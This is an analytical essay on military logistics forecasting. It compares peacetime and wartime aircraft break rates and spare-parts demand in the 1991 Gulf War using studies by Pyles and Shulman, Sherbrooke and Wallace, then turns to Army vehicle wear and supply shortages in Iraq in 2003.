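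The clearest evidence comes from the F-117A, for which Pyles and Shulman could break down crew reports by system. The aircraft relies on an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from its own measurements of motion, so small errors accumulate during a flight. In peacetime, crews often reported Code 2 navigation faults but almost never Code 3. During the war, Code 3 reports rose and Code 2 reports fell. Pilots can often manage with imprecise navigation on a training flight, but they need precise navigation to place a bomb on one building.

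If crews had only moved faults from Code 2 to Code 3, the total of the two would have stayed the same. It went up:

| F-117A sorties | Sorties | Code 2 and Code 3 breaks | Breaks per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 2,918 | 1,057 | 36.2 |
| At home, before and after | 2,838 | 812 | 28.6 |

The increase is about 27 percent. Pyles and Shulman give 24 percent, which they evidently calculated from rates rounded to 0.36 and 0.29. With nearly 3,000 sorties in each group, the gap is too large to attribute to chance if sorties are roughly independent. The home rates just before and just after the deployment were almost identical, so a gradual decline in the fleet is unlikely to explain the gap.

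If total breaks rose by 27 percent while Code 3 breaks doubled, this implies that regrading accounts for some of the Code 3 increase. The published totals do not separate the codes, so the split in this example is invented. If 12 of the 28.6 breaks per 100 home sorties were Code 3, doubling them would add 12 per 100 sorties, but the total rose by only 7.6. The other 4.4 would be faults that crews used to grade as Code 2.

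Even the 7.6 additional breaks would not all be due to wear. From October 1990, the F-117A wing allowed less error in the navigation system's position because crews would be flying much farther to their targets. Units that had been acceptable now failed, although their condition had not changed. Removals surged as maintainers pulled units that fell outside the new limit, surged again as they brought the spares on the shelf up to the same standard, and then settled at a higher level than before. A model trained on the earlier records would not have predicted this increase, even if it had forecast every unit's drift perfectly.

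Standards can also differ between bases in peacetime. Sherbrooke summarizes a 1968 study by Donaldson and Sweetland of two bases operating under very similar conditions. Crews at the two bases reported very different numbers of malfunctions, but electronic test equipment on board showed a negligible difference in the aircraft's ability to perform missions. Maintenance officers thought the most likely reason was that the bases had different policies about what to report.

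Pyles and Shulman also used the F-117A to test whether heavier use of mission systems explained the increase. They looked at the navigation system and the infrared system that crews use to aim bombs. Both are essential in combat and matter less in training, so Pyles and Shulman expected them to account for a much larger share of breaks during the deployment. The share was 30.6 percent for deployed aircraft and 29.0 percent for those at home. Breaks had risen by about the same proportion across the whole aircraft, which suggested to them that crews had become more demanding in general.

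The evidence that combat made crews more demanding is circumstantial. Shortly before the air war, senior commanders visited the deployed units and told crews that nothing on Iraqi soil was worth dying for. Pyles and Shulman link that message to the late-January rise in breaks on the F-15E, F-4G, RF-4C and F-117A. But the first combat missions began at almost the same time, so the effects of the message and the fighting cannot be separated in the monthly figures.

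### Aborts as a test for physical stress

Abort rates offered a way to look for stress in the other aircraft types, for which no data by system were available. Most mechanical aborts happen soon after the crew switches on the power or soon after take-off, before the hard part of the sortie. Stress during the sortie should therefore raise the break rate but not the abort rate, while stricter crew standards should raise both.

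Suppose an aircraft type has 10 breaks and 4 aborts per 100 sorties at home, and its break rate doubles in war. If stress alone caused the increase, there should be 20 breaks and 4 aborts. If stricter crews alone caused it, there should be about 20 breaks and 8 aborts. A result of 20 breaks and 6 aborts would suggest that both contributed.

Most of the real cases combined stress with other causes. In August 1990, the deployed F-15Cs' break rate was 230 percent of the home average, and their abort rate was 150 percent of it. Aborts also rose for the F-15E, F-16C, RF-4C, F-111F and F-117A, so stress could not be the whole explanation for any of them. During the air war, breaks rose proportionally more than aborts on all of these aircraft except the F-111F, a difference Pyles and Shulman attribute to harder sorties. On the F-111F, breaks and aborts rose roughly in proportion, which was evidence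 against stress as the cause.

Some of these judgments, including the one about the F-4G, rest on little data. The F-4G's abort rate at home rose by four percentage points in January and February, which made the deployed aircraft look good by comparison. But the few aircraft at home flew just over 150 sorties in February, so the rise amounted to about six extra aborts that month. Pyles and Shulman disregarded it and concluded that aborts among the deployed aircraft had risen.

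Only the A-10 fitted the pattern for stress. Its break rate rose as soon as it deployed, while its abort rate stayed close to its rate at home, but nobody identified the stress. Longer flights do not explain it, because A-10 sorties grew from about one hour at home to nearly two by November while the excess in breaks shrank. Bombing from medium altitude should have been gentler on the aircraft than the low flying crews practiced at home. An Air Force officer suggested that pilots were firing the aircraft's large gun more often. That may have mattered once the war started, but the break rate was already high early in the buildup, when attack aircraft were not allowed to practice with weapons.

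The abort test also assumes that damage from a sortie appears on that same sortie. A part that weakens on Monday's flight may fail when the crew switches on the power on Tuesday, which counts as an abort. Some of what looks like stricter judgment is then accumulated wear. The error can also go the other way. One reviewer of the study, an aircrew member, pointed out that crews who are already airborne tend to work around a fault and finish the mission, so the fault becomes a break after landing rather than an abort. Fuller use of equipment can have the same effect, since a weapon that fails only when the pilot releases it will not stop the aircraft from taking off. The test is therefore good evidence that stress was rarely the only cause, but it cannot measure how much stress contributed.

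### Faults that nobody could see

The EF-111A, which carried equipment for jamming enemy radar, had a low break rate, but this probably reflects limited testing more than reliability. Some jammer faults appear only in flight, when the equipment is cold and vibrating. To find them, a crew has to transmit while instruments on the ground check the signal. The Air Force would not set up a test range in the Gulf, because the transmissions would have revealed what it knew about Iraqi air defenses.

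The one exception came late in 1990, when a specialist squadron visited and tested the jamming equipment on 13 EF-111As. Reported breaks rose for a while and then fell again. If the equipment had simply become more reliable, testing should not have produced a rise.

Crews learned little more about their jammers in combat. They might suspect a fault if Iraqi radar operators tracked or fired on the aircraft a jammer was protecting. After the first few days, though, Iraqi air defenses were less active, so flights were often uneventful whether or not the jammer worked.

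Many other fighters carried external jamming pods, which also had hidden faults. In earlier exercises, as many as 30 percent of pod failures could not be detected on the ground. The Air Force sent traveling teams to test pods on parked aircraft in the Gulf, and fewer pods responded correctly on a team's first visit than on its last. After two weeks of war, 13 of the 169th Tactical Fighter Group's 28 pods were in repair or waiting for it. Crews had seldom used the pods at full power in peacetime, so planners had little basis for estimating how often the pods would fail.

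A model trained on the EF-111A's wartime break reports would predict that jamming aircraft need fewer repairs in combat, because the reports do not show whether anyone could have noticed a fault.

### How the detailed records were lost

Break rates do not show which part failed or whether anyone replaced it. At home, maintainers recorded those details in a database, the Core Automated Maintenance System, but the Air Force never fully extended it to the Gulf. Some bases there eventually had terminals with a satellite link to computers at home. Even so, deployed maintainers recorded fewer repairs per sortie than maintainers at home did, although their aircraft were breaking more often. The database alone would therefore wrongly suggest that aircraft failed less often in the war than at home.

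Pyles and Shulman interviewed maintainers and found several reasons for the gap. Some staff replaced parts without recording it, and some paper forms disappeared before anyone could enter them. Maintainers also left some work undone. They often put off fixing Code 2 faults until a Code 3 fault grounded the aircraft, and put off a few hard-to-reach ones until the war was over. When spares were short, they reloaded a flight-control computer or reseated a component instead of replacing it, and they extended the intervals for parts with fixed replacement dates.

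Supply records fared worse. Deployed units were supposed to send their transactions electronically to computers at their home bases, but the connections were unreliable. Some units mailed floppy disks instead, but the home computers rejected the transactions because they arrived out of order. In November 1990 the Air Force set up a central system in Virginia. Staff there later followed standard procedure and reused the tapes covering the period before February 1991, so the researchers could not copy them. Wallace (1993), in *Estimating Depot Maintenance Resources Consistent With Changing Force Structure Policies*, a Logistics Management Institute report, writes that somebody mistakenly overwrote a tape containing a history of all the wartime supply transactions. This may be the same loss.

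According to Wallace, the managers who forecast individual parts made little effort to recover valid figures. They regarded the war as an anomaly and mainly wanted to remove it from their calculations. That makes sense for forecasting next year's training, but it meant that the next war's planners would again start from peacetime averages.

The crews' debriefing forms survived because maintainers needed them every day to find out what to fix. Crews filled one in after each sortie, even when nothing was wrong, and units at home and in the Gulf used the same procedure throughout. Pyles and Shulman assume that the forms were highly accurate. This is reasonable for what crews reported, but the forms could not include faults that crews did not notice.

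The loss left them without reliable data on parts, so their argument relies on the assumption that demand for spares rose in proportion to breaks. Later analyses found that spares demand fell below the flying-hour forecast, so some of the additional breaks may have led to an adjustment or a temporary fix instead of a new part.

### Whether the war could improve later forecasts

Pyles and Shulman conclude that accurate prewar forecasts were impossible, and that the experience of Desert Storm cannot make forecasts for the next war more accurate. Break rates depended on how high crews flew, how far away their targets were, how the Iraqis defended themselves, and what commanders told the crews. All of these would be different in another war. They recommend that the Air Force rely less on forecasts and more on repair and transport that can switch quickly from one need to another.

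Pyles and Shulman's best evidence is how often informed people guessed wrong. Logistics staff widely expected desert flying to cause a surge in failures of the F100 engine, which powers the F-15 and F-16. No surge occurred, because engineers had already improved the design and pilots did less low-level flying than planned. Even with full knowledge of the war, Pyles and Shulman confidently but wrongly expected navigation and targeting to account for a larger share of the F-117A's breaks. They also could not explain why flying higher seemed to hold down breaks on the F-111E but not on the closely related F-111F.

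Peacetime data can still help predict wartime demand for parts, even though the details are hard to explain. Wallace used peacetime data to fit a formula in which the flying time between part removals grows with the square root of the flying time per landing. If sorties become four times as long, the formula predicts that each sortie will need about twice as many parts, whereas a forecast based on flying hours would predict four times as many. In checks against limited wartime data for the F-15C and the C-5 cargo aircraft, the formula reduced the error of the standard peacetime forecast by roughly 70 percent or more.

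This counterexample is real but limited. Wallace chose the formula after the war, knowing that the usual forecasts had been too high, and used the sortie lengths that crews had actually flown, which a planner would have had to guess beforehand. The formula was also tested on total demand across many parts, where errors in opposite directions can cancel, and Wallace describes it as preliminary. Pyles and Shulman's pessimism is better supported for individual systems, such as jammers or navigation units, than for a fleet's total demand.

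The paper's explanations deserve similar caution. It acknowledges that other explanations may be equally plausible, and that it could not explain the large differences between units flying the same type of aircraft. Four causes can raise a break rate, while hidden faults and unused equipment can lower it, so some combination will fit almost any result. The paper attributes a rise in October to training raids and one in January to commanders' instructions, but it had not predicted either. A stronger test would be to write down the expected change for each aircraft type before a deployment and then compare it with what happened.

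The causes of the 1991 rates matter to anyone using those rates in a new plan. The F-117A wing needed more navigation units largely because its crews flew five-hour missions and had set a stricter limit on error. If the aircraft flew from bases closer to their targets, the old limit might be good enough, and many of the units that maintainers removed in 1991 would stay in service.

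## What 700,000 sorties show about flying hours and parts demand

Wartime sorties are often much longer than training sorties, so a planner has to decide how to scale up the peacetime records. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, average sortie lengths for six types of fighter and attack aircraft ranged from about 1.3 to 1.7 hours in peacetime and from 2.4 to 5.3 hours in Desert Storm. A sortie three times as long needs three times as many spares if parts fail in proportion to flying hours, but no extra spares if they fail in proportion to the number of sorties.

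In 1993, the US Air Force rewrote its war plans to include longer fighter sorties. Its standard rule still assumed that demand for spares rose in proportion to flying hours. Sherbrooke calculated in a 1997 study for the Logistics Management Institute that the longer sorties, combined with this rule, would add $1.1 billion to the requirement for spares kits, before subtracting parts already in stock. The rule also made existing stocks look so inadequate that nobody believed the assessments. The Air Force stopped using the new plans to buy spares or assess units until analysts could find a better rule.

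### Removals as a stand-in for demand

Sherbrooke collected records of more than 700,000 sorties from 1993 to 1996, covering 24 types of aircraft, including fighters, transports and helicopters. The original plan was to link each sortie to the parts the unit then requested from supply. In a trial with one month of F-15 records from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, transaction numbers matched for only about 10 percent of the supply requests. A manual search by aircraft number matched fewer than a third.

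Sherbrooke therefore counted unscheduled removals from the maintenance records and called them "demands." The count left out parts that crews removed only to reach something else, parts they took to fix another aircraft, and parts with no defect. Sherbrooke also dropped groups with too few sorties and most of the very short and very long flights, which left about 381,000 sorties for the main analysis.

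### A small increase for each extra hour

For each type of aircraft, Sherbrooke fitted a straight line relating demands to sortie length:

*demands per sortie = demands on a one-hour sortie × [1 + slope × (hours − 1)]*

A slope of 100 percent means that demand is proportional to flying hours, and a slope of zero means that it depends only on the number of sorties. The average slope was 12 percent, or 7 percent after an adjustment for repairs that crews put off until the end of the day. Even the largest adjusted slope, 33 percent for the F-111E, was closer to zero than to 100 percent. For four fighters, including the F-117A, demand did not increase with sortie length. Sherbrooke recommended about 10 percent as a general planning factor and suggested that 20 percent might suit bombers, transports and helicopters better.

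If a one-hour sortie produces 0.20 demands for parts, the hourly rule, which makes demand proportional to flying hours, predicts 0.80 for a four-hour sortie. A 10 percent slope, in which each extra hour adds 10 percent of the one-hour demand, predicts 0.26. Over 1,000 four-hour sorties, the difference is 540 parts. The square-root formula that Wallace fitted to peacetime data in 1993 gives a figure between the two.

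| Sortie length | Hourly rule | Square-root formula | 20% slope | 10% slope | Sortie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 hours | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 hours | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Training sorties usually last longer than an hour, so a planner has to allow for their length too. If peacetime sorties last 1.5 hours and wartime ones last 4, a 10 percent slope multiplies demand per sortie by 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24. Demand per flying hour falls to slightly less than half its peacetime level.

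One reason for the weak link with flying hours may be that equipment also runs on the ground. Sherbrooke cites a 1976 study by Kern and Drnas in which equipment operated for twice as many hours as the aircraft flew. The ratio ranged from 1.18 to 2.71 depending on the equipment.

Parts demand depended on flight time more for some systems than for others. On the F-16C, the slope was about 22 percent for fire control, the equipment that aims weapons, and 32 percent for electronic warfare equipment. On the F-15C/D, the slopes were about 19 and 22 percent. As one might expect, demand for landing gear parts did not rise with sortie length on either aircraft, but neither did demand for F-15 engine parts. Maintainers at Langley had tried to sort the F-15's systems into those that wear with flying hours and those that wear with sorties, but demand in the flying-hours group depended on hours less than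 demand in the sorties group did.

Sherbrooke had too little data to estimate slopes for individual parts. The Air Force accepted the overall result for its wartime kits, so the total cost changed only modestly under the new plans, although the mix of parts in the kits changed substantially.

### How sortie order, mission and base can mislead

Sortie length had less effect on demand than three other factors: whether a sortie was the last of the day, what kind of mission it was, and which base flew it. When one of these varies along with sortie length, a simple regression can attribute its effect to length.

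Langley's F-15s needed 0.17 parts per sortie after the first of several flights in a day and 0.52 after the last. Crews often postpone non-urgent repairs until the day's flying is over. In most fleets the last sortie also tends to be slightly longer, so some of the postponed repairs appear in a regression as an effect of the extra minutes. When Sherbrooke added a variable for a sortie's order in the day, the slope of parts demand against sortie length for the MH-60G helicopter fell from 68 to 15 percent. Where an aircraft lands can matter even more. C-5 cargo aircraft needed 5.06 parts per sortie when they landed at their home base and 0.24 when they landed elsewhere, although both groups of flights averaged about four hours.

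The adjustment would be wrong if the last sortie of the day had caused all the faults that crews found after it. This could happen because a serious fault can end an aircraft's flying for the day. To test this, Sherbrooke looked at F-16Cs that flew several times in a day. Demand after the last sortie rose from 0.33 on days with two sorties to 0.44 on days with five, even though the last sortie was shorter on days with more sorties. That pattern is consistent with postponed repairs, but the increase of about 0.06 for each additional sortie is small compared with the 0.25 gap between last and earlier sorties. Faults that ended the day's flying probably explain part of that gap, so the adjusted slope of 7 percent may be somewhat too low.

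Mission type can shift the slope in the opposite direction. At Langley, practice air combat sorties averaged 1.32 hours and 0.39 demands, while cross-country flights averaged 1.64 hours and 0.27 demands. In practice combat, the F-15 turns at up to eight times the force of gravity. An analyst who pooled the two missions could conclude that flying longer reduces demand, a result Sherbrooke calls obviously absurd.

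Pooling data from all bases inflated the slope for the A-10 attack aircraft, which was 51 percent even after the adjustment for sortie order. Regular Air Force units needed 0.29 parts per sortie, while Reserve and National Guard units needed 0.12, perhaps because the regular units did more gunnery practice. The regular units' sorties were also about 0.3 hours longer, so in the pooled data much of the difference in demand between the two groups looked like an effect of flight time. When Sherbrooke analyzed the groups separately and averaged the results, the slope fell to 6 percent.

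Sherbrooke dropped many very short sorties because some had probably ended early when something broke, and dropped very long ones because they may have been different kinds of missions. Sherbrooke also counted negative slopes as zero. These choices, which were meant to give flying time every chance to show an effect, generally raised the average slope. They strengthen the case against the hourly rule, but the slopes for individual aircraft types are less certain. The first half of the F-117A data gave a statistically significant slope of 17 percent after adjustment, but the slope was negative when the second half was included.

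### No experiment and few long sorties

Sherbrooke originally proposed a controlled experiment in which the Air Force would fly sorties of different lengths while controlling for the aircraft's condition, the crew's skill, the mission and the base. The Air Force declined, mainly because of the cost of flying longer than training required and the disruption to normal training.

An invented example in the study shows how a helpful procedure can look harmful without such controls. Analysts try a new procedure on 50 aircraft and compare them with 50 others. The procedure lowers the share of aircraft that break from 35 to 20 percent among older aircraft and from 80 to 65 percent among newer ones. Yet overall, 56 percent of the aircraft under the new procedure break, compared with 44 percent of the others, because 40 of the 50 aircraft under the procedure are the newer, less reliable model. Statisticians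 call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Ordinary training also produced few long flights. Of the 7,020 Langley F-15 sorties in one regression, only 62 lasted 3.7 hours or more. The F-117A sorties in the study lasted 0.9 to 2.5 hours, but the aircraft's average Desert Storm sortie lasted 5.2 hours. Sherbrooke warns that extending the results to very long sorties is hazardous. A straight line that fits sorties of one to two hours could underestimate demand for a part that begins to overheat in the fourth hour.

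Some older evidence on long flights comes from a 1970 Boeing study of B-52D combat missions from three bases, where sorties averaged 4, 8 and 11.2 hours. It implies a slope of 20 percent, close to the 21 percent that Sherbrooke found for the later B-52H. However, each base had its own typical sortie length, so other differences between the bases could have affected the Boeing result. For the C-141 transport, one analyst found a slope of 22 percent and another found 100 percent, apparently from the same data.

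F-15 patrols over Southwest Asia in 1993 provide a more direct check for fighters. The patrols averaged 3.26 hours and produced 0.33 demands per sortie, fewer than the 0.39 from Langley's much shorter practice combat flights. Scaling the practice rate by hours would have predicted 0.96 demands, and a 10 percent slope would have predicted 0.46. The second prediction is closer but still too high, probably because patrolling is gentler on the aircraft than practice combat. The 10 percent slope applies when the same kind of mission gets longer, but a war usually changes the kind of mission too.

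### Comparing the two accounts of the Gulf War

Sherbrooke also compared forecasts with demand in the first 30 days of Desert Storm. The F-15Cs in the comparison flew from Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

| First 30 days of Desert Storm | F-15C | F-16C/D |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours, compared with plan | 236% | 142% |
| Sorties, compared with plan | 85% | 91% |
| Parts with forecasts over 25% too high | 84% | 81% |
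| Parts with forecasts within 25% | 7% | 10% |
| Parts with forecasts over 25% too low | 9% | 9% |
| Parts that flying hours predicted best | 58 | 23 |
| Parts that sorties predicted best | 214 | 117 |

For more than 80 percent of parts, the forecasts of demand per flying hour in the middle rows were well above actual demand. Yet Pyles and Shulman found that most aircraft types had about twice as many breaks per sortie during the air war as aircraft at home had during the buildup.

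The two accounts use different baselines. Sherbrooke compared wartime activity with the war plan, which called for more sorties than these aircraft flew. Pyles and Shulman compared deployed aircraft with aircraft training at home, which flew about half as many sorties. Repairs could therefore be far above the peacetime level and still below the forecast.

Sortie length may also explain much of the difference for the F-15C. Hours were 236 percent of the plan and sorties were 85 percent, so the average sortie was about 2.8 times as long as planned. If planned sorties were about as long as training sorties, a doubling of breaks per sortie would still reduce breaks per flying hour by 28 percent, and a forecast based on flying hours would be 39 percent too high. If breaks per sortie tripled, the same forecast would be 7 percent too low. The break rate of deployed F-15Cs was two to three times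 the home rate, so either error is possible.

Sortie length explains less for the deployed fighters as a whole. Their flying hours rose about 4.5-fold and their breaks about fourfold. If each break had led to as many parts requests as in peacetime, the hourly rule would have overpredicted demand by only about 12 percent, while a 10 percent slope would have predicted a 2.4-fold rise, which is far too low. Sherbrooke's table and the doubled break rates can both be right for the wider fleet only if the average break led to fewer parts requests than in peacetime.

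That is plausible, because crews judge what counts as a break, while a demand is a request for a part. Stricter grading raises the number of breaks even if no more parts fail, and maintainers fixed or put off some faults without replacing anything. The F-117A records are a partial check because they include minor faults as well as serious ones. Total reported faults per sortie rose by 27 percent, much less than the break rate did. But that figure includes the buildup, when most units flew only slightly more than in peacetime, so it can't show which scaling rule was right for the air war.

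Missing records could also account for part of the gap. Deployed units lost some supply transactions, and Sherbrooke does not explain where the table's demand figures came from. Missing requests would make any forecast look too high, which would favor the sortie rule because its forecast was lower for both aircraft. The table is therefore weaker evidence than the later peacetime records, which support the same conclusion and do not depend on wartime supply computers.

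Individual aircraft types and parts can also differ from the averages. The table covers only two aircraft types, and the break rate of a third, the EF-111A, was mostly below its home rate. Even for the F-15C, flying hours were the better predictor for 58 of 272 parts, and forecasts for 9 percent of parts were more than 25 percent too low. A kit with the right total number of spares can still run out of one of those parts and leave aircraft grounded.

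Planners can estimate spares better from removals, and the number of maintainers a unit needs better from the doubled break rate. Somebody has to inspect every broken aircraft, whether or not it needs a part.

### Parts demand also changes in peacetime

A scaling rule starts from a peacetime rate, which may itself be changing. *Modeling and Forecasting the Demand for Aircraft Recoverable Spare Parts* (Adams, Abell and Isaacson, 1993), a RAND study, examined how the Air Force estimated these rates for parts that it repairs and reuses. The service averaged the previous eight quarters, weighting each equally. This works well if the underlying rate is constant, but the study found that it generally was not. For example, if removals rise steadily from 13 to 20 over eight quarters, the average is 16.5, but the next quarter will probably have about 21.

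Analysts often measure variability by dividing the variance of the quarterly counts by their average. If removals happen independently and at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution and this ratio is 1. A part that averages 20 removals per quarter would then have about 15 to 25 in two-thirds of quarters. With a ratio of 4, the range would be about 11 to 29. Ratios above 1 are common for aircraft parts, and many modelers attributed them to removals that come in batches. Adams and colleagues found that batches were not usually the cause and that changes in the underlying removal rate played an important role.

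For parts with at least 15 removals per quarter, a forecasting method that gives recent quarters more weight reduced the typical error (root mean square) by 48 percent over a planning period of 10 quarters and by 38 percent over one of 13. It did not work well for parts with few removals. In a simulation with 1986 data, this method and a better estimate of variability cut the investment in spares from $3.71 billion to $3.47 billion, with roughly the same number of aircraft available.

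It also did not solve the problem of wartime rates. Adams and colleagues write that many wartime events are "essentially unknowable in advance," though they suggest that better methods might help forecasts adjust faster once a war has started.

Past demand was also a poor guide to which aircraft would need parts next. Sherbrooke took 234 days of flying by 39 F-15s at Kadena Air Base in Japan and split them into six equal periods. Aircraft that needed many parts in one period were not reliably more likely to need many in the next. The few correlations that looked significant came from aircraft with only one sortie in a period.

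More accurate flying plans would improve parts forecasts only modestly. Mills and colleagues found that flying hours tracked failures fairly well for all the parts of an aircraft type taken together, but poorly at finer levels of detail. In most years, errors in planned hours raised the overall forecast error by about 15 percent, so most of the error would have remained even if planners had known the exact hours.

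This variability makes it hard to recognize a wartime shift in demand for a single part. For the F-15 display part that Mills and colleagues examined, the highest quarterly removal rate was almost twice the average, so demand could nearly double in wartime and still be within its peacetime range.

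## Equipment wear in Iraq, Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

In Iraq in 2003, demand for some ground-vehicle parts far exceeded the Army's forecasts. By May, orders for Abrams track shoes, the metal links that make up a tank's track, were about five times what the Army had expected. Auditors could compare forecasts for individual items with later orders, which had been difficult after the 1991 war because supply records were lost. The studies below cover only Iraq and Afghanistan, so they don't show how accurate parts forecasts were in Ukraine or in the 2026 war with Iran.

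### Miles and hours compared with peacetime

The first public estimates put vehicle use well above peacetime rates. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told a House subcommittee in *The Potential Costs Resulting from Increased Usage of Military Equipment* that Army trucks were running at roughly 10 times their peacetime rate, tanks and other tracked vehicles at five times, and helicopters at twice. A Pentagon official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *DOD examines high operational tempo's effect on equipment* gave a range of two to eight times the peacetime rate.

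Two years later, CBO's *Replacing and Repairing Equipment Used in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2007) reported measured rates for individual types of equipment, and the rates for trucks were much lower.

| Equipment | Peacetime, per month | In the war zone, per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache attack helicopter | 15 hours | 38 hours | 2.5 |
| Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter | 21 hours | 62 hours | 3.0 |
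| Abrams tank | 45 miles | 200 miles | 4.4 |
| Bradley fighting vehicle | 50 miles | 290 miles | 5.8 |
| Older M113-based tracked vehicles | 45 miles | 60 miles | 1.3 |
| Humvee with built-in armor | 550 miles | 640 miles | 1.2 |
| Newer medium trucks | 160 miles | 110 miles | 0.7 |
| Long-distance cargo trucks | 780 miles | 1,790 miles | 2.3 |

The vehicle figures come from samples that usually covered 30 percent of a fleet or less. Even so, a single multiplier for all trucks would clearly have been wrong, because one type was driven more than twice as far as at home and another was driven less.

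The ratios for tanks and Bradleys are high partly because these vehicles drive so little in peacetime. Cold War planners expected combat vehicles to cover 250 miles a day for several months, so a Bradley's monthly mileage in Iraq was little more than one day's driving under that plan. Use in Iraq was far outside the range of the peacetime records, even though it was well within what engineers had designed the vehicles to do.

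Monthly averages also hide short bursts of heavy use. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005) estimates that during major combat, from March 19 to May 1, 2003, tanks and Bradleys went through the equivalent of three years of high-intensity training. That is roughly 25 times the training rate. The Marine Corps' amphibious vehicles took about five years' wear in six to eight weeks. Most of CBO's vehicle data come from later, steadier operations, so they can't be used to estimate how much wear the Army should have expected that spring.

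Use of Air Force aircraft increased much less. Holtz-Eakin compared flying hours in 2004 with the average for 1996 to 2001 and found rises of 47 percent for the B-1 bomber, 28 percent for transports and 23 percent for tankers. Hours for the A-10 and F-16 together rose by only 3 percent. These are averages for whole fleets, including aircraft that stayed home, so they understate the change for deployed aircraft.

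### Forecasts and orders in 2003

GAO studied nine items and found shortages of seven. It had chosen items that earlier reports described as scarce, so the result does not indicate how common shortages were across the supply system. GAO listed inaccurate forecasts as a cause of four of the seven shortages: track shoes, truck tires, lithium batteries and packaged meals.

| Item and month in 2003 | Monthly forecast | Actual demand | Actual ÷ forecast |
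|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams track shoes, April | 11,125 | 23,462 | 2.1 |
| Abrams track shoes, May | 11,125 | 55,313 | 5.0 |
| Bradley track shoes, May | 12,787 | 55,875 | 4.4 |
| Five-ton truck tires, April | 1,497 | 4,800 | 3.2 |
| Humvee tires, June | 5,800 | 15,224 | 2.6 |
| Cases of meals, March | 996,556 | 1,810,800 | 1.8 |

All the figures are worldwide except those for meals, which cover Iraq operations. The forecasts for track shoes date from March. GAO judged the main track shoe database unreliable, so it used figures the managers had reported to their headquarters and checked them against classified data.

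The forecasts in the table were not all wrong for the same reason. The meals forecast was wrong because the troop numbers fed into the model were too low. It was based on 50,000 people deploying in a 30-day period, but 100,000 did. Each person presumably ate about as much as planners expected, and the forecasts for other months were accurate.

Long distances, bad roads and extreme heat wore out track shoes faster. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Operation Iraqi Freedom (OIF) CAAT II Initial Impressions Report (IIR)* describes a division that replaced almost every shoe on its tanks and Bradleys within six months. Some track pads lasted less than 60 days. Demand for Abrams shoes more than doubled between April and May, after major combat had ended. The May total probably includes replacements that crews had put off during the advance, so orders are not a direct measure of wear.

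### An average with no wartime setting

The Army's usual model predicted demand for a part by averaging monthly demand for that part over the previous 24 months. An Army regulation indicated that the model should be able to switch to a wartime method, but the system in use before the invasion had no such setting.

Like the Air Force's eight-quarter average, this one lags behind rising demand. Suppose demand has been 10,000 a month for two years and then jumps to 55,000. After one month, the 24-month average is only 11,875. After three months it is 15,625, still less than a third of current demand. In June 2003, the Army's tire managers shortened their averaging period from 12 months to 30 days, and GAO reports that this helped them build up stock faster. With so short a period, however, a single unusual month can cause a large order. The shorter period also could not have prevented the first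 shortages, because manufacturers needed three to six months to deliver most tires.

Managers could override the model with their own judgment, but those responsible for tires and track shoes said their headquarters had given them no guidance about the operational plans, so they used data from Desert Storm and Bosnia instead. The published forecasts therefore combined a peacetime average with poorly informed human estimates, and GAO does not separate the two.

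The Army had a different model for its war reserves, the stocks meant to last until factories can increase production. The model accounted for expected wartime use, terrain and battle damage, but staff had not run it since 1999. The Army used it to plan for 180,000 lithium batteries in the first 45 days, or 4,000 a day. Actual demand was nearly 620,000 in the first two months, or about 10,000 a day. Officials blamed inaccurate usage and failure rates, and said the model left out some of the radios and other equipment that used the batteries. Leaving out equipment is an input error that would have mattered even if each radio had used as many batteries as expected.

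Track shoes provide the clearest evidence that a war reserve requirement was too low. In March 2003, the reserve held 5,623 Abrams track shoes, slightly more than the required 5,230, but this was only about a week's supply at April's rate of demand. Fully funding the requirement would not have prevented the shortage.

The tire reserve was too small even by peacetime standards, so it could have run out without any change in operating conditions. The requirement for five-ton truck tires was 259, but worldwide demand in February 2002, more than a year before the invasion, was 978. Only 16 tires were on hand when the war began.

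### Money, factories and transport

Better forecasts would not have solved all these problems. In fiscal 2003, demand for Abrams and Bradley track shoes was $257.4 million, but the managers spent only $151 million on them because they received too little authority to sign contracts, and received it at unpredictable times. Goodyear, the only supplier of Abrams shoes, nearly shut its track shoe plant in April 2003 for lack of contracts, just as demand was rising. The plant was due to make 20,000 shoes in May, when forces ordered more than 55,000.

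Battery managers talked to operational planners in the summer of 2002 and obtained $38.2 million to expand production. The number of manufacturers grew from one to three. Monthly output reached 114,772 batteries in April 2003, but demand that month was 330,600. GAO argues that an accurate earlier forecast would have shown the need for more manufacturers in time. That is plausible, though the Army would also have had to pay for the extra capacity well before the war.

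Some parts left the United States but did not reach the units. At one point the 4th Infantry Division needed 23,626 Abrams track shoes, but the supply system had shipped only 8,002, of which the division had received 1,028. A Marine battalion ordered 84 generators for its amphibious vehicles and received 15, although suppliers had sent 140. GAO could not trace the other 125 and attributed the generator shortage to distribution, not forecasting.

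In June 2003, the 3rd Infantry Division reported that 111 of its 185 tanks could not perform their missions for lack of parts. Its officials blamed a shortage of track shoes. The division also abandoned equipment because it had too few tires. The 4th Infantry Division was short of tires too, but reported no effect on its missions.

### Repairs per mile and hidden sand

A maintenance forecast can stay accurate at higher mileage if repairs rise in proportion to the miles driven. *Ground Vehicle Fleet Health* (Chappell, Holzer and colleagues, 2007), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, looked for signs that Army vehicles were deteriorating in Iraq. It found that wartime and peacetime maintenance looked similar. Repair rates for engines and transmissions, the main costs on most vehicles, were comparable to those at home. The notable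 exception was the suspension on tanks. A forecast scaled by miles might therefore have worked fairly well for engines but failed for parts that absorb shock from rough ground.

The finding is tentative because the records varied greatly between commands and from year to year, and reviewers at RAND raised substantive doubts about their quality. In early fiscal 2005, RAND and an Army analysis agency proposed tracking vehicles that returned from Iraq alongside similar ones that had stayed in the United States. The Pentagon agreed to the plan, but nobody carried it out.

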